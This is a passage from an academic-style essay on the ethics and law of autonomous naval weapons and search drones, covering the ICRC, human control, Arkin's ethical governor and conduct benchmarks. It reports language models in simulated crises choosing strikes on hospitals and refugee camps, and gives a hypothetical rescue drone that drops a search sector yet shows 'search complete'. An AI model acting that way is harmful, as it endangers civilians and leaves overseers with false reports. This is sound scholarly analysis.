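The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that protects victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict, has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention after a person activates them. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed or sound, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. A mine that explodes when a hull touches it fits this definition even though it uses no artificial intelligence. The definition excludes boats that only steer themselves and software that advises a person who then fires.

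The legal argument has four premises:

1. Distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack call for judgement about the particular case, and the law requires people to make that judgement.
2. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will strike, when or where.
3. That person must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.
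4. Nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The ICRC concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or have effects users cannot predict, and should tightly restrict the rest.

It singles out people because their legal status can change so fast. A sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. Some states take a white flag as surrender, and others as a request to talk. A swarm of weapons that could not recognise surrender or wounds might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none.

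It is easier to judge in advance whether an object will be a lawful target if it is military by nature. A warship usually remains a lawful target between the weapon's launch and its strike, but a civilian vessel carrying troops is one only while it is used that way. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Its example is a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine and that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger.

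This position permits more at sea than it seems to. A ban on targeting people directly still allows a machine to sink a frigate with 150 people on board, because the target is the ship. If the crew surrender or start climbing into rafts, their status changes, but the ship still has the same shape and much the same sonar signature. The rule would be stricter for small craft, because a militia may use the same model of speedboat as smugglers or fishermen.

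Critics mostly dispute the premise that the necessary judgement must be human. Supporters of machine judgement think software could make at least some of these assessments, perhaps better than a frightened sailor. The premise about the user's ignorance is harder to dispute, because it follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon, but how much that ignorance matters depends on the technology. If a weapon could recognise surrender, its user would have fewer unlawful outcomes to worry about. The ICRC therefore needs an ethical reason as well as a legal one to justify a ban that would outlast such progress. Peter Maurer gave one when he was ICRC president, basing the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people partly on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity".

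### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, tried to supply that reason. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates whether machines can target properly from whether they should. For the second question he assumes that the weapon works perfectly and hits only people whom the law allows an enemy to kill. His argument is roughly this:

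- Even a person whom an enemy may lawfully kill keeps a right to dignity.
- Respect for that right requires someone to consider whether using force is really necessary, as far as possible in the particular case.
- A machine cannot do this, because it has no understanding of what a life is worth.
- It is therefore wrong to leave the killing to a machine, however accurate it is.

The philosopher Peter Asaro had reached a similar conclusion from the law in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He finds an implicit requirement for human judgement in the law of war and derives from it a duty not to delegate the power to start lethal force. As Heyns explains the reasoning, people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, and they cannot hand over an authority they do not have. Kahn (2022) quotes Asaro's conclusion: "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision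 to take a human life".

Heyns compares programming a weapon to passing a law with a mandatory death penalty. The legislature decides that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and no judge may ask whether this particular defendant should. An autonomous weapon likewise applies a decision that people made in the abstract about someone they had not yet encountered.

Leaving the decision to a machine also removes the possibility of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler found a badly damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. A weapon set to use all the force the law permits would have fired. Heyns thinks people lose something when they can no longer hope for such restraint, even if they seldom receive it. Human Rights Watch also objects that autonomous weapons would dehumanise their targets by reducing them to data points.

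The premise about what dignity requires is the weakest. Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons compromise dignity too, and recommends drawing on several objections to autonomous weapons instead of relying on this one. The problem is particularly clear in naval war, where a stoker who drowns below deck after a torpedo strike had no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity, even though a human captain fired the torpedo. Heyns concedes that few targets in modern war have a real chance of mercy. He replies, correctly, that the hope of it has never been entirely excluded, but such a faint hope can hardly justify a ban by itself.

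Requiring a human decision could also harm civilians. If an accurate machine would kill fewer bystanders than a human crew, forbidding it means that some people die so that others are not killed by a machine. Heyns accepts this because he thinks the right to life protects a dignified life and not just survival. Civilians who would have lived if the machine had been used, such as fishermen, might reasonably disagree.

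Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot. He also counts a commander's choice of an area without civilians as a form of human control. His argument is therefore strongest against machines that roam widely and choose among people, and much weaker against a weapon that an officer sends to a particular place to sink a particular type of ship.

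### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He observed that people normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for its behaviour because they assume the maker or operator could foresee and control it. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither may be able to do so. Robert Sparrow, who later helped write the proposal on rescue equipment, applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

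Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He then considers who would answer if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. It seems unfair to blame the programmers for the weapon's choices if they could not predict them, especially if they had warned the navy of this. The commander ordered the mission but did not control which target the weapon chose. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. If these are the only candidates, no one can fairly answer for the deaths, and Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

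Most critics dispute the step about the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, report a reply by the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures keep people responsible. A commander who follows them will use the weapon only where it behaves as intended. One who uses it elsewhere is to blame for that choice, just as a captain who lays mines in a shipping lane is to blame if a ferry hits one.

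Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a commander can be in control without approving each shot, but they doubt that procedures are enough. Before launch, a commander would have to understand how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that setting, how well it resists tampering, whether her staff could switch it off in time, and how well they are trained. A rule that makes her responsible does not give her this knowledge. Roorda's reply therefore works when the commander knew or should have known the risk, but not for the unforeseeable failures Sparrow had in mind. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would prevent many such cases. Civil and criminal liability are a separate matter, since a court can hold someone liable who was not morally at fault.

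### Tracking and tracing

In the debate about weapons, "meaningful human control" became the usual name for the requirement these arguments support. Heyns traces the phrase to Article 36, a British campaign group. It spread quickly among diplomats, partly because nobody had said exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it with two necessary conditions taken from philosophical work on free will. Neither condition requires a person to press a button at the moment of the attack.

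*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. Good results do not prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Likewise, if the training pictures for a naval drone showed attack boats at full speed and fishing boats at anchor, its software might respond to the wake instead of the boat, and select a fisherman's boat as a target when he was racing home ahead of a storm.

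*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but think that only the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition. An example of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

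Control in this sense does not make an act right. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions for control and still be a war criminal.

Suppose a navy sends an armed uncrewed boat into a strait for six hours to attack one class of enemy patrol boat. The officer in charge wants to stop those boats from firing on tankers, but she does not want to kill sailors who have given up. If a patrol boat's crew has stopped the engine and is lowering rafts, she no longer has a reason to attack. A weapon that identifies targets only by the outline of the hull would fire anyway, so it fails the tracking condition, even if every boat it sank before was a proper target. Tracing depends on what the officer knows. If low sun confuses the camera, she must know this before she chooses the patrol hours, and she must accept that she will answer for the result.

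Suppose a drone is searching for a missing fishing crew, following a twelve-sector plan that a coordinator on shore has approved. A headwind drains the battery, and the software drops the ninth sector because the crew are least likely to be there. The coordinator might well have done the same. Twenty minutes later, a ferry reports a lifejacket drifting near that sector. If the software tracks the coordinator's reasons, it will move the sector up the list, or ask for another aircraft if the drone cannot reach it. It will do neither if it ranks the sectors only at take-off, because the ranking then reflects her reasons only while conditions stay the same.

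Tracing can fail here if the coordinator doesn't know that the software may drop sectors. When the screen shows "search complete", she will close the case in good faith. She has the authority to continue but doesn't know that anything is left to search. Similarly, coastguard officers in November 2021 called off a search because they believed that the people were safe.

### Decisions not to search

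Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account covers omissions as well as acts, though they do not discuss rescue operations. One of their examples is a person whose fear of open spaces stops him from going outside to help someone he could save without serious risk. They also want human control in civilian activities where lives are at stake. Some arguments against machine killing apply to searches more than others do.

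The ICRC's legal argument hardly applies to sea rescue. It rests on rules that govern attacks, which are acts of violence against an adversary, and dropping a sector from a search is not an attack.

The dignity argument applies only partly to sea rescue. Heyns distinguishes weapons from self-driving cars, which may kill someone but are designed to avoid it. By that standard, a search drone is more like a car. Nobody treats the missing crew as objects to destroy, and human planners also rank search sectors by probability. But Heyns's point about mercy has a counterpart in rescue. A coordinator can keep an aircraft out for another hour after the estimated survival time has passed, perhaps because the missing man's brother is sitting in her office. A program that ends the search at a fixed threshold would not allow for this. The extra hour usually finds no one, but it may save someone because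 survival estimates are sometimes wrong.

The concern about responsibility applies almost as fully to rescue drones as to weapons. If a drone skips a sector and someone dies there, there may be nothing to find, and people can easily attribute the death to the sea, whereas a weapon that hits the wrong boat leaves wreckage and leads someone to ask who fired.

An opponent of requiring a person to make rescue decisions can appeal to the common view that killing is worse than failing to save. Someone does harm by starting the events that injure another person, as when a gunner sinks a dinghy, and allows harm by not stopping events that began without them, as when a yachtsman sails past a sinking one. A practical reason for treating the two differently is that a person can avoid killing anyone but cannot rescue everyone, so a duty to save has to leave room for choice. If a drone that drops a sector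 from its search only allows a death, there is less reason to insist that a person make the decision.

Unlike the yachtsman, a rescue service took on the task before anyone was in trouble. The state equips it for that purpose, and people go to sea expecting it to come. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer acts worse than a sunbather who does the same, even though neither caused the danger.

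The rescue service's involvement also changes where others search. When a coordinator assigns a sector to a drone, the skipper of a nearby trawler searches somewhere else. If the drone then abandons that sector without telling anyone, a man in the water there is worse off than if the drone had never flown. Abandoning the sector is closer to taking help away from him than to failing to offer it. In war, the difference between harming someone and failing to help him may be smaller still, because the navy that has to search may have sunk the ship.

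Skipping a search sector is still not morally equivalent to firing a missile. When there are too few aircraft to search everywhere, leaving out the area where survivors are least likely to be, for good reasons, wrongs nobody. But a drone should need approval to abandon a search, though not to start one. If its battery forces it to skip a sector, it should report this immediately so that the coordinator can send something else.

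### Where control may be unworkable

All this assumes that a person can exercise meaningful control, but Albrecht, Braun and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that in some uses nobody can. They define such control strictly because they regard it as the only solution so far to the responsibility gap. The operator must be significantly involved in the decision and have the expertise to evaluate what the system proposes. They accept control by a person who can intervene in every decision or, in less sensitive cases, by one who monitors the system. Deciding only when and how to use the system does not meet their definition, because no person then controls the individual decisions made after launch.

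The technical barriers are worst under water. Water absorbs radio waves so strongly that ordinary radio links generally don't work there. Cables work, but only over limited distances. Sound travels further, but at only about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater, so a message from a submarine to an operator 15 kilometres away and her instant reply would take about 20 seconds in total. Bandwidth is limited on the surface too, and an operator who receives a few readings instead of a clear picture has little basis for a judgement.

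Even a perfect communications link would not remove the conceptual barrier to meaningful human control. A navy automates a task to gain speed and accuracy and to keep people out of danger. If an expert has to examine every important decision, much of the gain in speed is lost. If she has to keep up with the machine, she may approve proposals she cannot assess, or trust them against her own better judgement. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that meaningful control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. Where a responsibility gap is unacceptable, as they suggest it may be for weapons, they would allow at most software that supports a human decision or works in a team with people. In other cases, good evidence of safety may be enough to justify more autonomy.

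Albrecht and colleagues reach this conclusion partly because of how they define control. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a submarine could remain under control without exchanging any messages, if it followed its commander's reasons and she understood its limits. Albrecht and colleagues are also too quick to treat safety as a reason for removing the operator altogether. An operator on shore is out of danger and can still make the decision if the link works.

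But a submarine that is out of contact meets even the looser definition only for a limited time. The commander's reasons depend on facts that can change, such as whether a ceasefire has begun or a hospital ship has entered the area. The longer the submarine is out of contact, the more likely it is to act on outdated information. The alternatives that Albrecht and colleagues recommend have the same problem, because a team also has to communicate. A submarine might navigate by itself and come up to get permission before firing, but it would then risk giving away its position.

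### Limits in advance, or no deployment

One reply is that people can make the important decisions before launch and restrict the weapon so that those decisions remain valid. The ICRC proposes limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and would allow use only where there are no civilians. As far as feasible, a person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Otherwise, the weapon should destroy or disable itself.

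Limiting how long an armed boat is active reduces the area its commander has to know about. A fishing boat that makes 10 knots covers just over 3 nautical miles in 20 minutes. If the armed boat is active for 20 minutes, its commander has to know what is within about 3 miles of the patrol area to be sure that no such fishing boat can enter it. If it is active for six hours, she has to know what is within 60 miles. In a busy strait, she may be able to know this for 3 miles but not for 60.

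States adopted a version of this idea long before computers. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines requires certain mines to become harmless once the people who laid them lose control of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, as a further method, changing the surroundings instead of the machine. Their example is a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. A navy could similarly close an area to civilian ships, if it has the right to do so and the ships obey.

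Ship defences against incoming missiles already work within such limits. They engage objects at short range, and an operator can usually stop them. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* accepts full autonomy for some such defensive weapons but seeks to curb it in lethal ones. An armed autonomous submarine might qualify if it hunted only a known class of military submarine, in a small area, for a short time. It could still attack after a war had ended if it had not received the news, but the time limit would shorten the period in which this could happen.

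If a navy cannot set tight enough limits on a weapon, the remaining option is not to deploy it, so that it cannot kill anyone by mistake. This rules out machines that hunt individual people, and probably most that would select targets among small boats in crowded water. The navy may then have to send sailors instead or leave a convoy with less protection.

Narrow limits on area and time reduce the number of people a search drone can find, and grounding it because nobody can supervise it leaves its whole area unsearched. Neither restriction suits rescue very well, because someone may die if a drone stays in port. It makes more sense to limit which decisions the drone's software may make. A drone that has lost contact can keep searching and record where it has been, but only a person should declare an area clear or end the search.

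## The view that constrained machines may decide better than people

Tight limits on a weapon make sense if its software is a worse judge than the officer who launched it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that software could become the better judge. Although he does not expect a machine to behave perfectly in battle, he expects it to break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, so that fewer civilians die. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends this argument, presenting modern autonomous weapons, despite their limitations, as a further step towards less brutal wars.

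### Arkin's case against human soldiers

Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% of them admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war in combat, even after training.

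A machine need not feel anger, fear or a wish for revenge. It also has no life to protect, so it can hold fire while a target's identity is uncertain. Arkin adds that it could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow, and need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress often do. The people around it might also show more restraint, because it could record and report what they did.

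Arkin's evidence of deliberate misconduct comes mostly from wars on land, where angry soldiers meet civilians face to face. In the naval disaster he cites, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew misread information under stress. Naval crews usually fire at targets miles away, so confusion is probably a greater danger than rage, and Arkin's points about information matter more at sea than his points about emotion.

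Arkin's point about self-protection also proves less than it seems to. A boat with nobody on board can wait even if an officer on shore makes the decision. The point therefore supports taking the crew off the boat, but not taking the decision away from the officer. Arkin's partial answer is that distance makes killing easier for people, and he cites concerns about the "numbed killing" that remote weapons allow. The officer would also need a working link to the boat.

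One of his examples can be used against his argument. He cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Historians have since questioned the figure. If it is roughly right, many soldiers were reluctant to kill, and an autonomous weapon would not hold back in the same way unless someone programmed it to.

### The ethical governor

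Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of the software he has in mind and tested it on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. He named it the "ethical governor" after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it works in four steps:

1. **Evidence.** The program turns sensor data and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the mission area" or "the target is near a hospital". It goes no further unless its certainty about the target exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
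2. **Prohibitions.** It compares the statements with a list of what the laws of war and the mission's orders forbid. A single match blocks the attack.
3. **Obligations.** It looks for an order that requires force against this target. If there is none, it blocks the attack, even though nothing forbids it.
4. **Expected harm.** Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries every firing position that would destroy the target and discards those that break a prohibition. It keeps the position with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries the next weapon, and if no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

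The last step depends on a table that sets how much collateral damage is allowed for a target's military importance, which the prototype rated from 1 to 5. It allowed no damage at 1, a low level at 2, a medium level at 3 and 4, and a high level at 5. These values were hypothetical, but any real version would need a similar table. In one test, the simulated aircraft found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The program chose a position that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. It had applied its rules correctly, and the people who filled in the table had in effect already decided that such a death was acceptable.

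In a naval version, an armed uncrewed boat might guard an anchorage with orders to attack any enemy fast attack craft that enters. The orders rate these craft at 2. The boat detects one with 95% certainty, above the 90% threshold. A dhow with five fishermen on board lies 150 metres beyond the craft. The boat's control software proposes firing a missile.

The craft is inside the area, and it is neither a hospital ship nor a rescue boat, so no prohibition applies. The order to attack such craft creates the obligation. But the missile can kill people up to 200 metres from where it hits, so the fishermen are in danger wherever the boat fires from. The program rates this as medium harm, which is too much at level 2, so it rejects the missile and evaluates the gun. From the south, rounds that missed would fly towards the dhow, but from the west they would fall in open water. The program sends the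 boat to the west of the craft and lets it fire.

At 80% certainty the governor would have blocked the attack, and the boat could have gone closer for a better look. A captain with twelve sailors on board might not have dared to, so this is the kind of case that best supports Arkin's view. The case is less clear if the boat is guarding a troopship, because waiting then puts the troops at risk.

The threshold also helps only if the software can estimate its own uncertainty accurately. Sparrow and Lucas raise this problem about a related proposal, in which a weapon would consult a human supervisor whenever the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. They point out that estimating this risk may be no easier than identifying the target. If the software calculates a 95% probability that a fishing boat is a warship, the mistake will pass the first step.

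If the crew of the attack craft stop the engine and start lowering a raft, the governor can withdraw permission, because it reviews the evidence afresh each time the control software proposes an action. But it will do so only if another part of the program can turn the camera image into the statement "the crew are abandoning ship". Otherwise the governor never applies the rule against attacking shipwrecked sailors. Arkin lists better recognition of who is a combatant among the "daunting problems" that remain.

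Another gap, which matters particularly at sea, is that the governor reviews only proposals to use lethal force. If enemies have surrendered or been wounded, the algorithm's rule is to hold fire and tell friendly forces to take them prisoner, and on the water that message could bring rescuers. But if the boat sinks its target and sails away from the swimmers, there is no proposal to review. To carry out the duty of rescue, the boat would also need software that can make it act.

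### Why the sea suits machines

Sparrow and Lucas expect that if robots can learn to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones anywhere, it will be on and under the sea. The open ocean has few vessels, and radar and sonar distinguish warships from civilian ships better than cameras and other sensors distinguish fighters from civilians on land. The task looks easiest in submarine hunting, because few civilian submarines have the size or sound of a military one, and those few mostly work around oil rigs and undersea cables.

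Since 1979 the US Navy has used versions of CAPTOR, a moored mine that detects enemy submarines by sound and launches a torpedo at them without human approval. It has caused no great international protest. Sparrow and Lucas warn against overinterpreting the lack of protest, because the mine stays in one place, poses little threat to surface ships, and had killed no civilians by the time they wrote.

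They also identify four cases in which telling targets apart remains very hard:

- A neutral country's warship may carry the same guns as an enemy's, so the weapon has to judge its nationality from where it has been and how it is behaving.
- An enemy ship may have surrendered.
- A ship may be too badly damaged to fight, or even to signal that it is giving up.
- A merchant ship may be carrying troops. An autonomous weapon is unlikely to be able to stop and search it, as a naval boarding party could.

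Programmers could avoid some of these mistakes by allowing the weapon to attack only ships that are firing. But the weapon could then no longer ambush a fleet or close off an area, two of the main reasons for wanting it.

Fishing boats raise the merchant-ship problem on a smaller scale and much closer to shore. A wooden boat may carry four men who are fishing and one who is reporting warships by radio. Even good sonar can't reveal what he is doing, because the hull is the same with or without him. The advantage Sparrow and Lucas describe therefore applies in deep water against purpose-built warships. It largely disappears in a crowded strait, where small armed boats are most likely to operate.

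#### Proportionality and precautions

Sparrow and Lucas disagree about whether machines will be able to judge proportionality. Sparrow thinks the judgement requires a grasp of how the world works that computers will lack for the foreseeable future. Lucas is more hopeful, and sees improving on limited human judgement as an important potential benefit of these weapons. They agree that the judgement is easier at sea in one respect, because an attack on a warship in open water seldom endangers civilians.

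Other parts are harder. Wind, waves and tides spread fuel and wreckage, so damage to fisheries or reefs is hard to predict, and people disagree about how much it matters. The lives of enemy sailors also count morally, though not in the usual reading of the law. Sparrow and Lucas give the example of killing many troops who pose no immediate threat, when the attacker knows that the troops' side has agreed to surrender the next day. A governor like Arkin's would block this attack only if someone had lowered the importance assigned to the target in time.

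The law of naval warfare also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to identify their targets. Whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on the danger to the people who have to take it. An uncrewed submarine can use active sonar, launch a sensor buoy or surface for a look without putting anyone at risk, so it may have to take precautions that a crewed submarine need not. It may even have to wait for a person's permission before attacking. Sparrow and Lucas note that, on the strongest version of this argument, fully autonomous attacks would be unethical.

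Arkin's point about self-protection therefore also supports keeping an operator involved. If a machine can wait because nobody is on board, it can often wait for an operator as well. A navy can reply that losing the vessel may endanger the sailors who depend on it, and that a precaution which gets it sunk is not feasible. That reply is convincing during a battle, but much less so when an uncrewed boat is shadowing a lone trawler and there is no fighting nearby.

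### Recognising surrender

Even a weapon that never confuses a warship with a ferry may attack people who have surrendered. The first of two difficulties that Sparrow (2015) distinguishes in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* is perception. To recognise surrender, a weapon must see what people are doing, not just identify an object such as a tank or a frigate.

Second, surrender depends on intention. People who surrender intend to stop fighting, and to show this so clearly that it would be unreasonable for the enemy to miss it. The signs vary between countries and types of unit. Some people also fake them in order to attack, which is perfidy, a war crime, so a weapon needs some way to tell a false surrender from a real one. If it treats every signal as real, any enemy boat can raise a white flag until the weapon has left, but if it learns to reject the signal after one false surrender, it may kill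 the next crew that is really surrendering.

An uncrewed boat usually cannot take prisoners, which further complicates surrender at sea. Sparrow accepts that people who surrender to a machine may return to the fight after a reasonable time if nobody comes to detain them. This gives their enemies a reason to suspect every surrender to a machine, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous. This is another reason to send rescuers promptly, because people taken aboard a ship can no longer rejoin the battle.

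Naval custom reduces the first difficulty. Warships signal surrender with flags and lights, which machines can already recognise fairly well. A submarine can surrender by underwater telephone, or by surfacing under a white flag while the crew go on deck or into the boats. Of the solutions he considers, Sparrow prefers confining autonomous weapons to settings like these.

He also considers a radio beacon that would signal surrender on an agreed frequency. Ships could easily carry one, but it would solve the problem only if states agreed that anyone who had not switched one on remained a target. That would be terrible for a crew whose beacon had failed along with the electrical system, and militias in small boats might never have had one.

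How much this matters depends on how long the weapon runs by itself. A heavy torpedo may travel for up to 40 minutes. If the target surrenders in that time and the torpedo sinks it anyway, Sparrow calls this a tragedy but not a crime, because the ship was a lawful target when the officer fired. He describes such a weapon as on a "tight leash". An uncrewed submarine that hunts across a wide area for weeks is on a "long leash". The officer who sends it knows that nobody will check whether the ship it attacks has surrendered. Sparrow leaves open whether this amounts to denying the enemy any chance to surrender, which the law forbids a commander to order. The charge seems fair at least where a navy had a weapon that could recognise signals of surrender and sent a cheaper one that could not.

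### Testing a machine's conduct

Arkin's argument compares machines with people, so testing it requires measurements of both. Tests of machines are now appearing. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, describe a benchmark funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They start with five principles, that a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break these into 43 attributes, such as classifying bystanders correctly, and then into 121 behaviours. The lowest level consists of 135 "observables", which a computer can read from the records of a simulated mission. One might be whether the drone detected a particular vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that showed it.

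Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on conditions such as fog, rain and altitude. The easiest condition sets the rating, so a scene with thick fog but almost no rain counts as easy. This prevents a drone from earning credit for conditions that may not have affected it. If the drone passes, it scores the difficulty of the test, with a small adjustment for how clearly it passed. An attribute's score is the lowest among the tests passed, and a separate "confidence" figure is the share of tests passed.

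The score and the confidence can move in opposite directions. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30 with 100% confidence. On a second run it fails the easiest test. Its score rises to 50, because the lowest test it passed is now harder, and its confidence falls to about 67%. Anyone comparing drones by score alone would therefore prefer the worse run.

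To test the benchmark, Diller and colleagues programmed a simulated quadcopter to search an area and report military equipment such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 different set-ups, varying its direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, how many civilians there were and how close they stood. The drone was good at classifying enemies, bystanders and other objects, and it usually completed its mission. But its confidence was low on not marking targets near bystanders, even in easy conditions. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

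The drone could recognise bystanders but did not reliably take them into account. This suggests that better cameras alone will not make a weapon lawful. It also gives some support to Arkin's design, because a governor adds the missing check. At sea, an autonomous boat might recognise swimmers and still fire at the ship beside them.

Diller and colleagues say that simulation cannot measure whether a physical off switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering, and that breaking principles down into tests takes much expert labour. Their simulated scenes also lacked the waves and spray that hide a swimmer. Most importantly for Arkin's argument, no human crew flew the same missions, so the results cannot show whether the drone did better or worse than people.

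#### Language models and the law of war

Other researchers have tested language models, which armed forces are considering as advisers to commanders. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and Llama-3.1. In each crisis, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included attacks on military targets such as warships and airbases, sites with both civilian and military uses such as ports, and purely civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

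All three models chose to strike some civilian targets. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 such strikes per crisis and Llama-3.1 averaged 3.47. These were rare among as many as 252 choices per crisis, but each one appeared to break the rule of distinction directly. Drinkall also used data from past wars to estimate the civilian casualties from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target. The average estimate rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Arkin expects machines to be steadier than people because they have no emotions, but these models' strikes became more harmful as the crisis went on, whatever the cause.

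The list labelled the civilian targets as hospitals or refugee camps, so a governor would have blocked every strike on them. The experiment is therefore evidence against leaving models unconstrained, but it provides little evidence about constrained ones, which would not have such labels outside a simulation.

*WARBENCH* (2026) covers 136 scenarios and a wider range of models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92.0% for compliance with the law of war, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31.0%. The gap matters because a boat that loses contact with shore may have to rely on whatever model fits on board. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19% and restricted weapons 11%. The stronger models sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had several military aims to balance,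 while the small ones broke basic rules.

A model's refusal rate did not indicate how lawfully it acted when it took part. No model refused a scenario set in the post-Soviet region, although those scenarios involved the same violence as the others. A navy therefore could not treat refusals as evidence that a model understood the law.

### Is better on average good enough?

Even if machines outperform crews in future tests, they may not perform well enough. Sparrow sets out three standards that a weapon might have to meet in recognising surrender, and they apply equally well to other mistakes. The lowest is to do as well as soldiers actually do. The second is to do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, as people already expect of them. The highest is to be almost perfect, because nobody who has surrendered may be attacked. People who judge weapons only by the number of deaths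 should accept the lowest standard. Those who think that each potential victim has a right to reasonable care should ask for at least the second.

Near-perfection is too much to require. Sparrow and Lucas note that morality "demands perfection" where killing is concerned, but it demands this of people too, and navies still use human crews. If a machine made half as many mistakes as a crew, more innocent people would die if navies insisted on the crew. The lowest standard is too weak, however, because an average does not show who is harmed by the mistakes. Suppose crews wrongly attack ten of every 10,000 civilian boats, of all kinds, while software wrongly attacks only five, all of them long wooden boats of a type built by one fishing community. That community may be in more danger than before, even though the total has halved.

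Its members may also be less able to protect themselves. A fisherman who fears a nervous gunner can stop his engine and hold up his empty hands, but he doesn't know which feature of his boat triggers the software or what to change. He may stay ashore instead. Sparrow and Lucas think merchant ships might also avoid waters where autonomous weapons operate, even if the risk of an accidental attack were tiny. They think freedom of navigation could suffer as much from such fears as from real danger.

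Shared software creates another problem, because one flaw can make every vessel in a fleet err at once. Suppose 100 crewed boats each have an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong vessel in a given month. They average one wrongful attack a month, and the chance of ten or more in the same month is less than one in ten million. Now suppose 100 uncrewed boats run the same software, with a flaw that makes every boat attack the wrong vessel when a rare combination of light and weather occurs, in one month out of 200. This fleet averages only half a wrongful attack a month, but all 100 attacks happen in the same month.

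Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths should still choose the software, but there are good reasons to hesitate. Sinking a hundred ferries and trawlers could widen a war in a way that a single mistake would not. After one crew's error, other captains can take more care, but a shared flaw may cause the same error across the fleet before anyone has understood the first case. An enemy can also look for what triggers the flaw and set it off deliberately, so a failure that was rare in testing may become common in war. In the software's favour, engineers can correct a shared flaw once for every boat, whereas each new crew has to learn from scratch. A navy could also run different software on different boats, or halt the whole fleet after one unexplained attack if it can still communicate with the boats.

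Autonomous weapons should also be compared with the best realistic alternative. Arkin compares machines with frightened and angry soldiers, but a navy with uncrewed boats can use a calm officer on shore and give her a governor as well. If the governor stands between her and the weapon, it can block her orders but cannot propose an attack. If it blocks an order by mistake, people may die on a ship that needs defending, but it cannot sink a fishing boat that no person chose to attack. When the communications link works and there is time to use it, this arrangement provides most of what Arkin wants from the machine. His argument for letting the machine fire by itself is strongest when neither condition holds and the targets are unmistakably military, as in defence against missiles or the hunt for submarines in deep water.

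## The view that operator and machine should decide as partners

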